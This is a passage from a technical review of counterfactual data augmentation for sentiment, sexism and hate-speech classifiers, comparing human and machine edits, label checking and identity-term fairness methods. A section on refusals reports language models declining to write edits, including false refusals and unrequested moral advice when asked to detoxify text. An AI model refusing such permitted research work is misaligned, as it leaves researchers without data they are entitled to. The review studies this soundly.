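1. Train a simple classifier with one weight per word, and list the words with large weights.
2. For each listed word, search for two reviews with opposite labels that are almost identical apart from one listed word each, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". Keep the word if the best pair is similar enough.
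3. Look up antonyms for the words kept, and accept an antonym only if its weight has the opposite sign.
4. In every training review, replace all these words with their antonyms and reverse the label.

In Kindle book reviews, the classifier gave "free" a weight of −1.41 because the word is common in bad reviews. Replacing "boring" with "interesting" turns a bad review of a free book into a good one. After training on such edits, the weight of "free" was −0.92.

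The table gives accuracy in percent. People wrote the edited test texts.

| Edits in the training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Kindle sentences, original | Kindle sentences, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Antonym swaps, words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Antonym swaps, words chosen by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
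| Written by people | 81.8 | 86.9 | – | – |

Antonym swaps using fewer than 300 hand-picked words did almost as well as human edits on the edited film reviews. However, they lowered accuracy on original texts, by as much as 13.6 percentage points for Kindle reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute such losses to weakening spurious correlations that still help on the original test data. But human edits weaken those correlations too, without lowering accuracy on the original film reviews, so the crudeness of the swaps probably also contributes.

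Antonym swaps suit reviews because opinion words have opposites, but insults and names of groups usually don't. In the sentence about women, replacing "emotional" with its antonym only produces a different prejudice.

*Controlled generators* can make more kinds of changes. The best known is Polyjuice, a version of the language model GPT-2 that edits a sentence according to a code for the type of change, such as negation or word replacement. It has no information about the classification task, so it reverses the label only by chance. Sen and colleagues cite its developers' finding that 40% to 63% of its outputs keep the original label, depending on the task.

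*Retrieval and editing* uses passages from real texts to guide the edits. In CORE (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022), a search model searches unlabelled texts for passages that could help reverse the original's label, and GPT-3 then edits the original with those passages in its prompt. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared CORE with other methods by training RoBERTa on film reviews and testing it on four other sources. Average accuracy was 85.6% without edits, 88.9% with human edits and 89.9% with CORE. EDA, which randomly replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps words without changing the label, reached 90.4%. For sentiment, much of the benefit may therefore come from more varied training text, whether or not the edits change the label.

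*Longer rewrites* do not require the edit to be minimal. In NeuroCounterfactuals, by Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), a language model adapted to positive or negative reviews writes a new text that must contain certain words from the original. This should make incomplete edits less of a problem, since more of the content changes. But the two texts in a pair differ in much more than the label, so the classifier can learn from more differences, including irrelevant ones.

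*Prompting* has a language model make the whole edit, given the text and an instruction to reverse its label with few changes. It needs no dictionary or search model but offers little control over which words change.

### Finding the span, rewriting it and checking the label

*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) classifies prompting separately from two-step methods, which first find the words that determine the label and then replace them. Recent systems combine the two approaches and check the label of each edited sentence. In the sentence about women, the words that determine the label are "too emotional to run a company". A language model might change them to "as able to run a company as men", and another model would then classify the new sentence. The system keeps the edit only if the label has changed.

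*Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that produces harmless texts closely resembling harmful ones. Several language models mark the span that violates a moderation policy, and the system uses the spans they agree on. It rewrites each span to comply with the policy, then classifies the text again and discards it if it still counts as a violation.

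The team tested this on advertisements and toxic comments, and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC). PR-AUC summarises precision at every level of recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1, or 100 points. The largest gain was 6.3 points. The best ratio of edits to originals depended on the task.

Too many edits can make a classifier worse, and a simple count suggests why. If each harmful post gets one harmless rewrite, the words left unchanged appear equally often in harmful and harmless texts. With five rewrites per post, those words appear five times as often in harmless texts as in harmful ones, so they become evidence that a text is harmless.

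Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, use the classifier itself to find the span. Their system, DICT, works on natural language inference as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa on the original data. For each premise, pick the three phrases that get the most weight in its last attention layer, the part of the network that determines how much each word influences the others.
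2. Blank out each phrase in turn, and have the language model Qwen2.5 fill the gap in several ways that should produce the target label.
3. Score each result by how much it raises RoBERTa's probability for the target label.
4. Train Qwen2.5 to prefer high-scoring results to low-scoring ones, and generate the edits again.
5. Keep edits that raise the probability by more than 0.7, and retrain RoBERTa on these and the originals, with a weight λ on the edits.

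On 20,000 difficult pairs from SNLI, the larger version of DICT produced 16,403 usable edits. F1 was 58.3 without edits, 61.3 with an existing set of human edits and 64.9 with DICT, but the human edits were not made for these pairs. DICT's gain depended on λ, the weight given to the edits. F1 was 61.7 at λ = 0.2, peaked at λ = 0.6 and fell to 60.9 when edits counted as much as originals.

DICT changed RoBERTa's prediction in 82% of cases, compared with 71% for the best earlier method in the comparison. However, RoBERTa also chose the phrases and scored the results, so this figure does not show how often the correct label changed. Checking edits this way could be self-defeating for harmful text. Suppose a classifier relies on insults, and a rewriter deletes the insult from a hateful post but leaves the hateful claim. The prediction flips, so the post enters the training data labeled as harmless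 and strengthens that reliance. The same check would reject a harmless rewrite that keeps the insult in a friendly or quoted use, though such examples would do the most to reduce the reliance.

### Human and machine edits of sexist and hateful texts

Sen and colleagues compared human edits with edits generated by Polyjuice, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a much smaller open model. The sexism data had 1,244 sexist and 1,610 non-sexist originals. The hate speech dataset, DynaHate, had 6,503 hateful and 5,759 harmless originals. The human edits came from earlier projects, and the prompts for ChatGPT and Flan-T5 closely followed the instructions given to the human editors.

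For each task, the team trained classifiers on six sets of equal size: one with originals only, one with originals and human edits, three with originals and edits from a single generator, and one with originals and a mixture of human and machine edits. In the five sets with edits, the edits made up half of the texts for the hate-speech task and a quarter for the sexism task. The share was lower for sexism because the human editors had only turned sexist texts into non-sexist ones.

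The out-of-domain tests for sexism were three other datasets and the HateCheck cases about women. For hate speech, they were four other datasets, including posts from Reddit, Gab and Twitter, and all of HateCheck. The main results are macro-F1 scores for RoBERTa, averaged over five runs:

- Human edits lowered scores in-domain but raised them on almost every out-of-domain test.
- ChatGPT's edits also helped out of domain, but less than human edits, especially for hate speech.
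- Polyjuice's and Flan-T5's edits gave poor out-of-domain results.
- The mixture did best for sexism, and human edits alone did best for hate speech.

In every run, the differences between training with human edits and training on originals only or with ChatGPT's edits were statistically significant. Classifiers built on Flan-T5 and on simple word vectors showed the same general pattern. ChatGPT often labeled the test texts better than the trained classifiers did. But it did much worse on a sexism dataset published after its launch, so the older test sets may have been in its training data.

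Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits per generator and task without looking at the originals. Of the 300 machine edits for each task, 57% left the label unchanged for sexism and 70% for hate speech. For ChatGPT alone, the figures were 14% for sexism and 42% for hate speech. By subtraction, they were about 79% and 84% for Polyjuice and Flan-T5 combined.

Sen and colleagues conclude that those two generators change too little. The average number of words changed supports this only in part:

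| Source of the edits | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 |

For sexism, people changed about as many words as Flan-T5 did, so the choice of words must matter more than the number. Flan-T5 turned "Men are more willing to take risks than women" into a claim that men are less willing, which replaces one stereotype with another. People would more likely have removed the comparison.

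ChatGPT's edits have the opposite problem. It often replaced a casual remark with a formal statement about equality, which changed the style as well as the content. Its hateful edits were repetitive, and the five easiest for a classifier to learn all contain "filthy". One of those five is about the coronavirus and attacks no group. Such edits can create new spurious correlations between formal prose and harmlessness, or between "filthy" and hate.

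### What a wrong label teaches the classifier

The earlier example with three features can be extended to failed edits. Suppose half of the training data are originals, in which content always agrees with the label, and half are edits that should reverse all the content. If a share w of the edits leave the content as it was, content contradicts the assigned label in those texts. The correlation between content and label is then 1 − 2w among the edits and

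½ [1 + (1 − 2w)] = 1 − w

over the whole set. Style still has a correlation of zero, because every edit keeps the style and reverses the label. Failed edits therefore don't make the classifier rely on style again, but they weaken the evidence that content matters. With ChatGPT's failure rate for hate speech, the correlation between content and label falls to 0.58. With the combined rate for Polyjuice and Flan-T5, it falls to 0.16, so the classifier has little left to learn from.

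In the sexism data, every wrong label marks a sexist text as non-sexist. Suppose half of the training texts are sexist originals and a quarter are edits labelled non-sexist. If 79% of those edits are still sexist, 28% of all sexist texts in the training data are labelled non-sexist. If only 14% are still sexist, as with ChatGPT's edits, the share is 7%. The classifier learns to label sexist texts as non-sexist, particularly those that resemble the failed edits.

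### Checking labels with a second model

Even an imperfect check removes many wrong labels. Suppose 420 of 1,000 edits have failed, as with ChatGPT's edits for hate speech, and the checking model is right 85% of the time on both good and failed edits. It keeps 493 of the 580 good edits and 63 of the failed ones, so the share of wrong labels drops from 42% to 11%. It also discards 87 good edits, which probably include many of the subtle ones.

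*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the choice of checking model matters. The study had 15 models judge edits of news, film reviews and inference pairs, and compared the results with the judgements of 90 people. The most reliable judges had no extra training on the dataset and came from a different model family than the generator. Models trained on the dataset were better at classifying ordinary texts but were often among the worst at judging edits. This is another reason to doubt a check by the classifier that the edits are meant to improve.

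Even the best model judge's estimate of the success rate differed from the human estimate by 22.78% on average. People found that all the inference edits in the sample had changed the label, while the models' estimates were 14 to 62 percentage points lower. For film reviews, people judged only 42% to 73% of the edits successful, and the models' estimates were usually higher. (The paper gives these differences the opposite sign, which would put some success rates above 100%.) Filtering edits with these judgements discards good edits when the models underestimate success and lets wrong labels through when they overestimate it. Labels that agreed more closely with people's judgements also produced better classifiers.

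Some systems keep rewriting a text until a classifier changes its prediction. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) returns each failed attempt to the language model with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence. For news topics, Polyjuice changed BERT's prediction in 14.8% of cases, a single prompt to Llama3.3-70B in 41.6%, and repeated attempts with written feedback in 90.0%.

The team also trained classifiers on edits that a smaller model, OLMo2-7B, had produced in this way. On film reviews, accuracy was 77.9% without edits, 92.7% with human edits, and between 87.9% and 93.1% with machine edits, depending on the feedback. But for inference pairs with an edited hypothesis, accuracy was 40.9% without edits, 58.4% with human edits, and between 37.5% and 44.1% with machine edits, even though at least 73% of the machine edits had changed BERT's prediction. A changed prediction is therefore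 a poor substitute for a changed label on this task. The same may be true for implicit hate, whose label also depends on what a text implies.

### Newer comparisons

The generators in Sen and colleagues' study date from 2023 or earlier. Bae and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to edit sexism data from the same source, and tested RoBERTa on original texts, on human edits and on statements from another source. These are the accuracies in percent:

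| Training data | Original texts | Human edits | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.7 | 49.2 | 81.0 |
| Originals with human edits | 91.8 | 91.8 | 83.1 |
| SALAD, with GPT-4o-mini edits | 93.1 | 88.5 | 83.4 |

The machine edits matched the human ones on the other source. However, SALAD also changes the training objective to move the model's internal features for a text away from those of its edit and towards those of a copy with unimportant words masked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the edits. The 0.3-point lead is also too small to mean much.

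Logical fallacy detection is another task in which classifiers flag too much. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) had a language model write 703 pairs of valid and fallacious arguments with minimal differences, and added them to DeBERTa's training data. F1 on data like the training data rose by only 0.4%, but the false positive rate on 300 examples from Reddit dropped from 64% to 26.7%. Testing only on the original source would have missed almost all of the benefit. The remaining false positive rate would still be far too high for moderation.

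### Refusals and gaps in coverage

A language model may also refuse to write the edit, for example when asked to turn a harmless text into a hateful one. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models generate hateful texts and filtered out the refusals before labelling the rest. Sen and colleagues found that in 2023 ChatGPT sometimes responded to the same prompt with a hateful text and sometimes with a refusal. Their filter missed some of the refusals, including one that recommends kindness and respect, and these went into the training data labelled as hate.

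A better filter can solve that problem. For *SynthDetoxM* (2025), a collection of toxic texts with detoxified versions, researchers trained a separate classifier to recognise refusals. But filtering cannot supply the missing edits. In *Limited Effectiveness of LLM-based Data Augmentation for COVID-19 Misinformation Stance Detection* (2025), removing refusals left fewer training texts. Refusals were not the only obstacle in that study, because even GPT-4o, which had the lowest refusal rate at 3.8%, produced little or no improvement.

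Models also refuse some requests to make hateful text harmless. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to detoxify texts and counted unrequested moral advice as a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 32%, depending on the model and dataset. Texts about nationality were 1.63 times as common among the refusals as in the data, texts about religion 1.49 times, and texts about gender and sex 0.81 times. At an overall refusal rate of 20%, refusals would remove about 33% of the edits for nationality and 16% for gender and sex. The classifier would then have fewer harmless counterparts for posts about nationality and be more likely to keep relying on their wording.

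The instruction in that study was to detoxify each text "while preserving the original meaning", so the correct label may stay the same. For example, "Women are too emotional to run a company" might become "Women may find the emotional demands of running a company difficult". This edit changes the style, but the correct label is still "sexist". Anyone who uses detoxified texts as harmless examples therefore has to check that the edit removed the prejudice as well as the rude words.

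If language models write only the harmless versions, every machine-written text in the training data is labelled harmless. As with CATO's copies, a classifier could then predict the label partly from whether a text is machine-written, and label hateful posts as harmless when somebody has polished them with a language model. Adding machine-written paraphrases of both hateful and harmless texts would weaken that correlation.

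## What label-changing edits do to sexism and hate-speech classifiers

Macro-F1, the main measure in the comparison of human and machine edits, combines missed abuse, which hurts the people targeted, with false positives, which can cause people to lose harmless posts or their accounts. Two earlier studies used the same collections of human edits, and the second counted the two errors separately. After training on the edits, classifiers caught more abuse from new sources, but they usually also flagged more harmless posts that mention women or minorities.

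### The two sets of edits

Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) collected the sexism data for *Call me sexist, but* from tweets and psychological questionnaires. Crowd workers were paid 20 cents per edit to make the sexist texts non-sexist, and nobody edited texts in the opposite direction. For example, a label-changing edit could turn "women are usually not as smart as men" into "women are usually not as tall as men". Other workers then labelled the edits, and the team discarded the 2.3% that were still sexist.

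A text in this dataset counts as sexist if either its opinion or its phrasing is sexist. A tweet that insults a woman with a gendered slur is therefore labeled sexist because of its wording, even if it expresses no view about women.

The hate-speech edits come from DynaHate and change labels in both directions. To make a hateful entry harmless, Vidgen and colleagues' annotators often changed the target, for example from "black people" to "the local council", or replaced hostility with praise. A second annotator checked every edit.

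| Dataset | Harmful originals | Harmless originals | Edits labelled harmful | Edits labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 1,244 | 1,610 | 0 | 912 |
| Hate speech | 6,524 | 5,767 | 5,096 | 5,852 |

### Better on new sources, worse on the old one

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) trained BERT and logistic regression, which has one weight per word, on these two datasets and on Kaushik and colleagues' film reviews. Each classifier trained either on originals only or on a set of the same size that included edits. Edits made up half of that set, or a quarter for sexism. The out-of-domain tests were tweets labelled for sentiment, posts from a competition on detecting sexism, and tweets about immigrants and women. The team kept edits out of all the tests. These are the macro-F1 scores:

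| Task | Classifier | In-domain, originals only | In-domain, with edits | Out-of-domain, originals only | Out-of-domain, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | BERT | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment | Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Sexism | BERT | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Sexism | Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech | BERT | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
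| Hate speech | Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Edits lowered every in-domain score and raised every out-of-domain score. The in-domain test for hate speech seems to have been unusually easy. Vidgen and colleagues' final classifier scored only 0.76 to 0.78 on tests from the same rounds of data collection, but those tests included edits.

### Changing the group or changing what the text says about it

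The 2021 study also compared two kinds of edits. *Construct-driven* edits change the words most closely tied to what the classifier should detect, which are opinion words for sentiment, gender words for sexism, and slurs and names of groups for hate speech. For example, one edit replaces "females" with "AI" in a claim that females should not commentate on sport. *Construct-agnostic* edits make any other change, such as adding a negation. A program sorted the edits by looking up the added and deleted words in word lists, and it was right on 89 of the 100 pairs the team checked.

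In the sexism data, 79% of the edits change a gender word. In the hate-speech data, only 23% change a slur or the name of a group, while 55% change an opinion word. The term "construct-agnostic" is misleading for hate speech because it covers edits that turn an attack on Muslims into praise, and the attack is what made the text hateful. In these two tasks, the term mostly separates edits that change what the text says about a group from edits that change the group.

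Sen and colleagues trained BERT on sets in which 10% or 20% of the texts were edits, either all of one kind or an equal mixture of both kinds. Construct-driven edits gave the best out-of-domain macro-F1 for sexism, especially at 20%, while the mixture did best for hate speech.

They also looked at the words with the largest weights in logistic regression. After training on edits, these included more gender words and slurs, and fewer words like "football" that merely reflect the topics in the training data. The team counted this as progress, although gender words are not sexist in themselves.

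### More abuse caught, more harmless posts flagged

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) therefore tested classifiers on posts that mention gender or another identity, selected from the earlier out-of-domain tests. The sexism test had 1,178 sexist and 1,046 non-sexist posts, and the hate-speech test had 625 hateful and 865 harmless ones. They also used HateCheck, but tested the sexism classifiers only on its cases about women. In each table cell, the first number is for training on originals only and the second is for training with edits.

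| Test | Classifier | Macro-F1 | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, identity posts | BERT | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.44 → 0.24 |
| Hate speech, identity posts | Logistic regression | 0.40 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.31 | 0.93 → 0.53 |
| Sexism, identity posts | BERT | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.16 → 0.37 | 0.64 → 0.33 |
| Sexism, identity posts | Logistic regression | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.19 → 0.29 | 0.71 → 0.56 |
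| Hate speech, HateCheck | BERT | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.24 → 0.08 | 0.35 → 0.13 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.52 → 0.61 | 0.45 → 0.50 | 0.47 → 0.28 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | BERT | 0.49 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.57 → 0.41 |
| Sexism, HateCheck | Logistic regression | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.32 |

Macro-F1 rose and misses fell in all eight comparisons, but the false positive rate rose in seven. On the identity posts, BERT trained with the edits caught about 365 more sexist posts and wrongly flagged about 220 more non-sexist ones.

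That looks like a good trade only because more than half of the posts in the test are sexist. Suppose instead that 2% of 10,000 posts mentioning gender are sexist. The same error rates then give:

| Training | Sexist posts caught | Sexist posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 72 | 128 | 1,568 | 0.49 |
| With edits | 134 | 66 | 3,626 | 0.42 |

The classifier now wrongly flags about 33 more non-sexist posts for each additional sexist post it catches, and macro-F1 falls instead of rising. With these error rates, the edits reduce total errors only if more than about 40% of posts are sexist. For BERT on hate speech, the threshold is about 26%.

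Macro-F1 can also rise when a classifier gets no better at telling sexist from harmless texts. On the HateCheck cases about women, BERT trained with edits flagged 16 percentage points more of the sexist cases and 17 points more of the harmless ones than without them. Its macro-F1 still rose from 0.49 to 0.53 because 373 of the 509 cases are sexist, so flagging more cases of both kinds raises the score.

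Lowering a classifier's decision threshold makes it flag more posts without any new training data. We can estimate the effect from the odds ratio, which is the odds of flagging a sexist post divided by the odds of flagging a non-sexist one. For BERT trained on the original sexism data, this ratio is about three. If it stayed the same at a lower threshold, BERT would catch about 63% of sexist posts at a false positive rate of 37%. BERT trained with edits caught 67%, so the edits may have added only about 4 points. The same calculation for hate speech gives 63% without edits, compared with the 76% that BERT caught with them, so there the edits seem to have improved the classifier itself.

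### How the edits make gender words look sexist

Suppose 80 of 100 sexist posts and 40 of 100 non-sexist posts contain a gender word. We then replace half of the non-sexist posts with edited versions of sexist ones. What a gender word implies now depends on what the editors did:

| Non-sexist half of the training data | Non-sexist posts with a gender word | Share of posts with a gender word that are sexist |
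|---|---|---|
| 100 originals | 40 | 67% |
| 50 originals, 50 edits that remove the gender word | 20 | 80% |
| 50 originals, 50 edits that keep the gender word | 60 | 57% |
| 50 originals, 25 edits of each kind | 40 | 67% |

Edits that remove the gender word make that word a stronger sign of sexism, while edits that keep the word and change the claim make it a weaker one. The two effects can cancel out when a dataset contains both kinds of edit.

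The word weights reported by Samory and colleagues fit this account. In a logistic regression trained on tweets, adding edits raised the weight of "girl" from 2.94 to 3.28 and that of "man" from 2.05 to 2.80. "Women", which had not been among the five strongest signs of sexism, reached 3.19. Among the signs of a non-sexist text, "people" became stronger and "kid" and "person" entered the top five, probably because editors replaced gendered words with them. Sen and colleagues (2023) found that hateful edits with an added identity word were easier for a classifier to learn, and warned that such edits strengthen the association between identity words and hate.

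A woman who reports that her manager called women too emotional to lead has to mention women, and so does anyone who objects to the remark. Sen and colleagues worry most about classifiers wrongly flagging such posts, because platforms would then silence the people they mean to protect. However, the 2022 study has no separate error rate for disclosures or reports of abuse, so this harm is an inference from the results for harmless posts that mention identity in general.

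The comparison by type of edit partly supports the explanation. When edits made up 20% of the training data, construct-driven edits gave BERT the highest false positive rate on HateCheck for both tasks. On the identity posts, they clearly gave the highest rate only for hate speech. For hate speech on HateCheck, the mixture produced fewer false positives than construct-driven edits, and its macro-F1 was no lower.

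The one case where false positives fell, from 0.24 to 0.08, also fits. BERT got some harmless HateCheck cases right only after training on edits, including statements like "I absolutely adore Muslims". Most hate-speech edits change opinion words, so the training data contained many friendly sentences about the same groups. But HateCheck is not a fully independent test here, since DynaHate targets much the same weaknesses and 21 DynaHate entries match HateCheck cases apart from capitals and punctuation. On real tweets about identities, the same training raised the false positive rate.

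### Could the direction of the edits explain the result?

All the sexism edits are labelled non-sexist, which could change the error rates regardless of the words the editors chose. Sexist texts make up 44% of the training data without edits and 50% with them, which by itself should make the classifier flag slightly more texts as sexist.

The edits could have a larger, less obvious effect if BERT can recognise edited texts, as it often could with film reviews. It could then label those texts non-sexist just because they were edited. Two thirds of the unedited texts are sexist, because unedited sexist texts make up 50% of the training data and unedited non-sexist texts make up 25%. Posts from new sources are all unedited, so BERT would flag too many of them as sexist.

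This can't explain the hate-speech results, where the edits changed labels in both directions. The share of hateful texts fell slightly, from 53% to about 50%, yet BERT's false positive rate on identity posts rose from 0.36 to 0.43.

For sexism, the 2022 study offers a partial check, because all the edits run in the same direction but only some change gender words. These are the error rates on in-domain posts that contain a gender word:

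| Training data | BERT, false positives | BERT, false negatives | Logistic regression, false positives | Logistic regression, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 20% construct-agnostic edits | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 20% construct-driven edits | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 20% mixed edits | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Only the edits to gender words clearly raised false positives in logistic regression, but in BERT the other edits raised them almost as much. The direction of the edits may therefore explain part of BERT's increase, perhaps because BERT is better at recognising edited text. Training on sexism edits in both directions would test this, but the dataset has edits in only one direction.

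A German study shows that edits can also shift errors the other way. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, collected texts in four rounds, each with a different method. Most texts in the last round were label-changing edits in both directions. The team added 800 texts from one round at a time to the training data of a German language model and tested it on the German HateCheck. The table gives the percentage of cases it got right:

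| Added texts | Share hateful in that round | Direct threats | Implicit derogation | Harmless profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.6 | 74.5 | 96.0 |
| Written freely to fool the classifier | 46% | 85.7 | 71.1 | 100.0 |
| Translated from DynaHate | 74% | 99.3 | 97.9 | 95.0 |
| Newspaper sentences | 1.5% | 66.5 | 43.5 | 100.0 |
| Mostly label-changing edits | 39% | 55.7 | 44.2 | 99.0 |

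Training on mostly hateful texts made the model catch more hate, and training on almost entirely harmless texts made it catch less, so the mix of labels probably matters. It isn't the only influence, because the edited texts reduced the detection of threats even more than the newspaper sentences did, although far more of the edited texts were hateful. Editors may have caused this by leaving threatening words in texts they made harmless. Combining all four rounds worked much better, raising macro-F1 on HateCheck by almost 20 points.

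### Did the classifiers stop relying on style?

Neither of the two English studies tested classifiers on the same content written in different styles. Lower weights on words like "football" show that a classifier relies less on the topics of its training data, but they don't show whether it relies less on writing style.

In theory, edits that change the label but keep the style should weaken the link between the two. The sexism edits can't remove that link, because they replace only half of the non-sexist texts. If 80% of sexist texts and 20% of non-sexist texts are rude, and the edits are as rude as the sexist texts they came from, the share of non-sexist texts that are rude rises to 50%. That is still below 80%, so rudeness remains a useful sign of sexism.

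The 2021 study came closest to testing style with an adversarial test, in which a program replaced words in the in-domain texts with synonyms. For hate speech, this lowered BERT's macro-F1 by 8 points after training with edits (from 0.93 to 0.85) but by 2 points after training on originals alone. For sexism and sentiment, the drop was 4 points with edits and 6 without. Sen and colleagues conclude that edits made classifiers no more fragile, but the hate-speech result contradicts this. A second adversarial test, which replaced names of people and places, hardly affected any of the classifiers.

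Samory and colleagues found that BERT trained with label-changing edits was better at telling sexist from non-sexist messages when the phrasing was uncivil, so it probably relied less on rudeness in general. Overall, the evidence that these edits reduce reliance on style is weak for sexism and weaker for hate speech.

### Newer models

Later experiments with the same edits, including those with RoBERTa and Flan-T5, confirmed the gains on new sources. But they mainly reported macro-F1 or accuracy, which don't show whether stronger models have the same tradeoff between misses and false positives.

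Current language models do well on HateCheck without training on edits. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, prompted four of them in September 2026 and found balanced accuracies between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases. The error rates for BERT in the 2022 study correspond to balanced accuracies of about 0.7 without training on edits and 0.9 with it. HateCheck has been public for years, so the newer models' training data may include it.

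The remaining errors go in both directions. Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. BERT trained on the sexism edits instead flagged too many harmless posts about women. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged too many comments. With a gender-neutral definition of sexism and no examples in the prompt, it wrongly flagged about 270 comments and missed about 71. Adding examples reduced these errors to about 238 and 59.

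## Identity terms, slurs and dialect

After training on label-changing edits, classifiers flagged more harmless posts that mention women or minorities. Other methods target such words directly. Some train the classifier to give equal scores to texts that differ only in dialect or in the group they name. Others estimate how much certain words contribute to a prediction and remove that contribution. A group's name is part of a post's content rather than its style, but the right label rarely depends on which group a post mentions, so a classifier that reacts to the name makes much the same mistake as one that reacts to tone.

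### Three ways to equalise identity terms

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a probability of 2%. They wanted the score to stay nearly the same when one identity term replaces another. They compared three methods:

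- *Blanking* replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't tell which group a text names.
- *Augmentation* adds copies of the training texts with other identity terms and the same labels.
- *Counterfactual logit pairing* adds a penalty for scoring a text and its copy differently.

A logit is the number g(x) that the classifier turns into a probability, f(x) = σ(g(x)). If J is the ordinary loss and x′ is a copy of x with randomly swapped identity terms, logit pairing minimises

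Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E |g(x) − g(x′)|,

where the sums run over the training texts and E is the average over possible swaps. (In practice, the program draws one swap per text.) Probabilities of 98% and 2% correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, so with λ = 1 the pair above would add 7.8 to the objective. Augmentation has no such term. It rewards correct labels on both texts, and the scores may still differ.

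The team trained a small neural network on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the three methods and holding back 12 others. The table shows the average difference in probability after a swap, measured on short harmless comments from another forum. It also shows the scores for the two example sentences.

| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
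|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blanking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blanking made the two scores equal by raising the lower one, so the classifier now flags both sentences at the usual threshold of 0.5. Because the placeholder replaces every identity term in the training data, including those in toxic comments, the classifier learns to treat it as a sign of toxicity. The placeholder alone scored 0.54, while single identity terms averaged 0.12 after logit pairing. Augmentation barely helped on the forum comments, and it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless sentences built from templates.

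None of the methods greatly reduced the gap for identity terms outside the training list. Even logit pairing closed only a sixth of it, so anyone using that method needs a nearly complete list of groups. Blanking identity terms also misses differences that involve more than one word, as in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

Overall performance hardly changed. The probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method. Among comments with identity terms, however, the methods that closed the gap passed more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones. Strong pairing also raised the average difference in recall between two groups from 0.082 to 0.112. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.05), that difference fell slightly, to 0.078, but the gap after a swap was still 0.071.

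### When swapping the group changes the right label

"That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*. Logit pairing pushes the classifier to give both sentences the same score, which must be wrong for one of them. Augmentation copies the "toxic" label to the second sentence, where it is wrong. Swapping the group can also make a harmless text toxic, as when "black power" becomes "white power".

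The team reasoned that asymmetric pairs are more common among toxic comments. If a comment is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about a vulnerable group, most swaps make it harmless or meaningless, while a harmless comment usually stays harmless after a swap. They therefore tried a version of logit pairing that applies the penalty only to harmless comments.

The penalty was applied only to non-toxic comments, but with λ = 1 it also had the unintended effect of reducing the average gap on toxic comments from 0.241 to 0.029. This happened because the network had learned almost the same internal vector for every identity term and used those vectors in toxic comments too. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity between these vectors was 0.81 with λ = 5, compared with 0.25 in the ordinary network.

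To see how this affects detection, the team compared the ordinary classifier with strong pairing on toxic comments that contain identity terms. Strong pairing missed 83 comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 new ones. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had an asymmetric counterpart, so even a perfect filter for asymmetric pairs might recover only about a third of the missed comments. Labelling each pair by whether the group matters, as Demir and colleagues later did for language models' answers, deals with these asymmetric cases but takes much more work than a rule based on the toxicity label.

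### African American English

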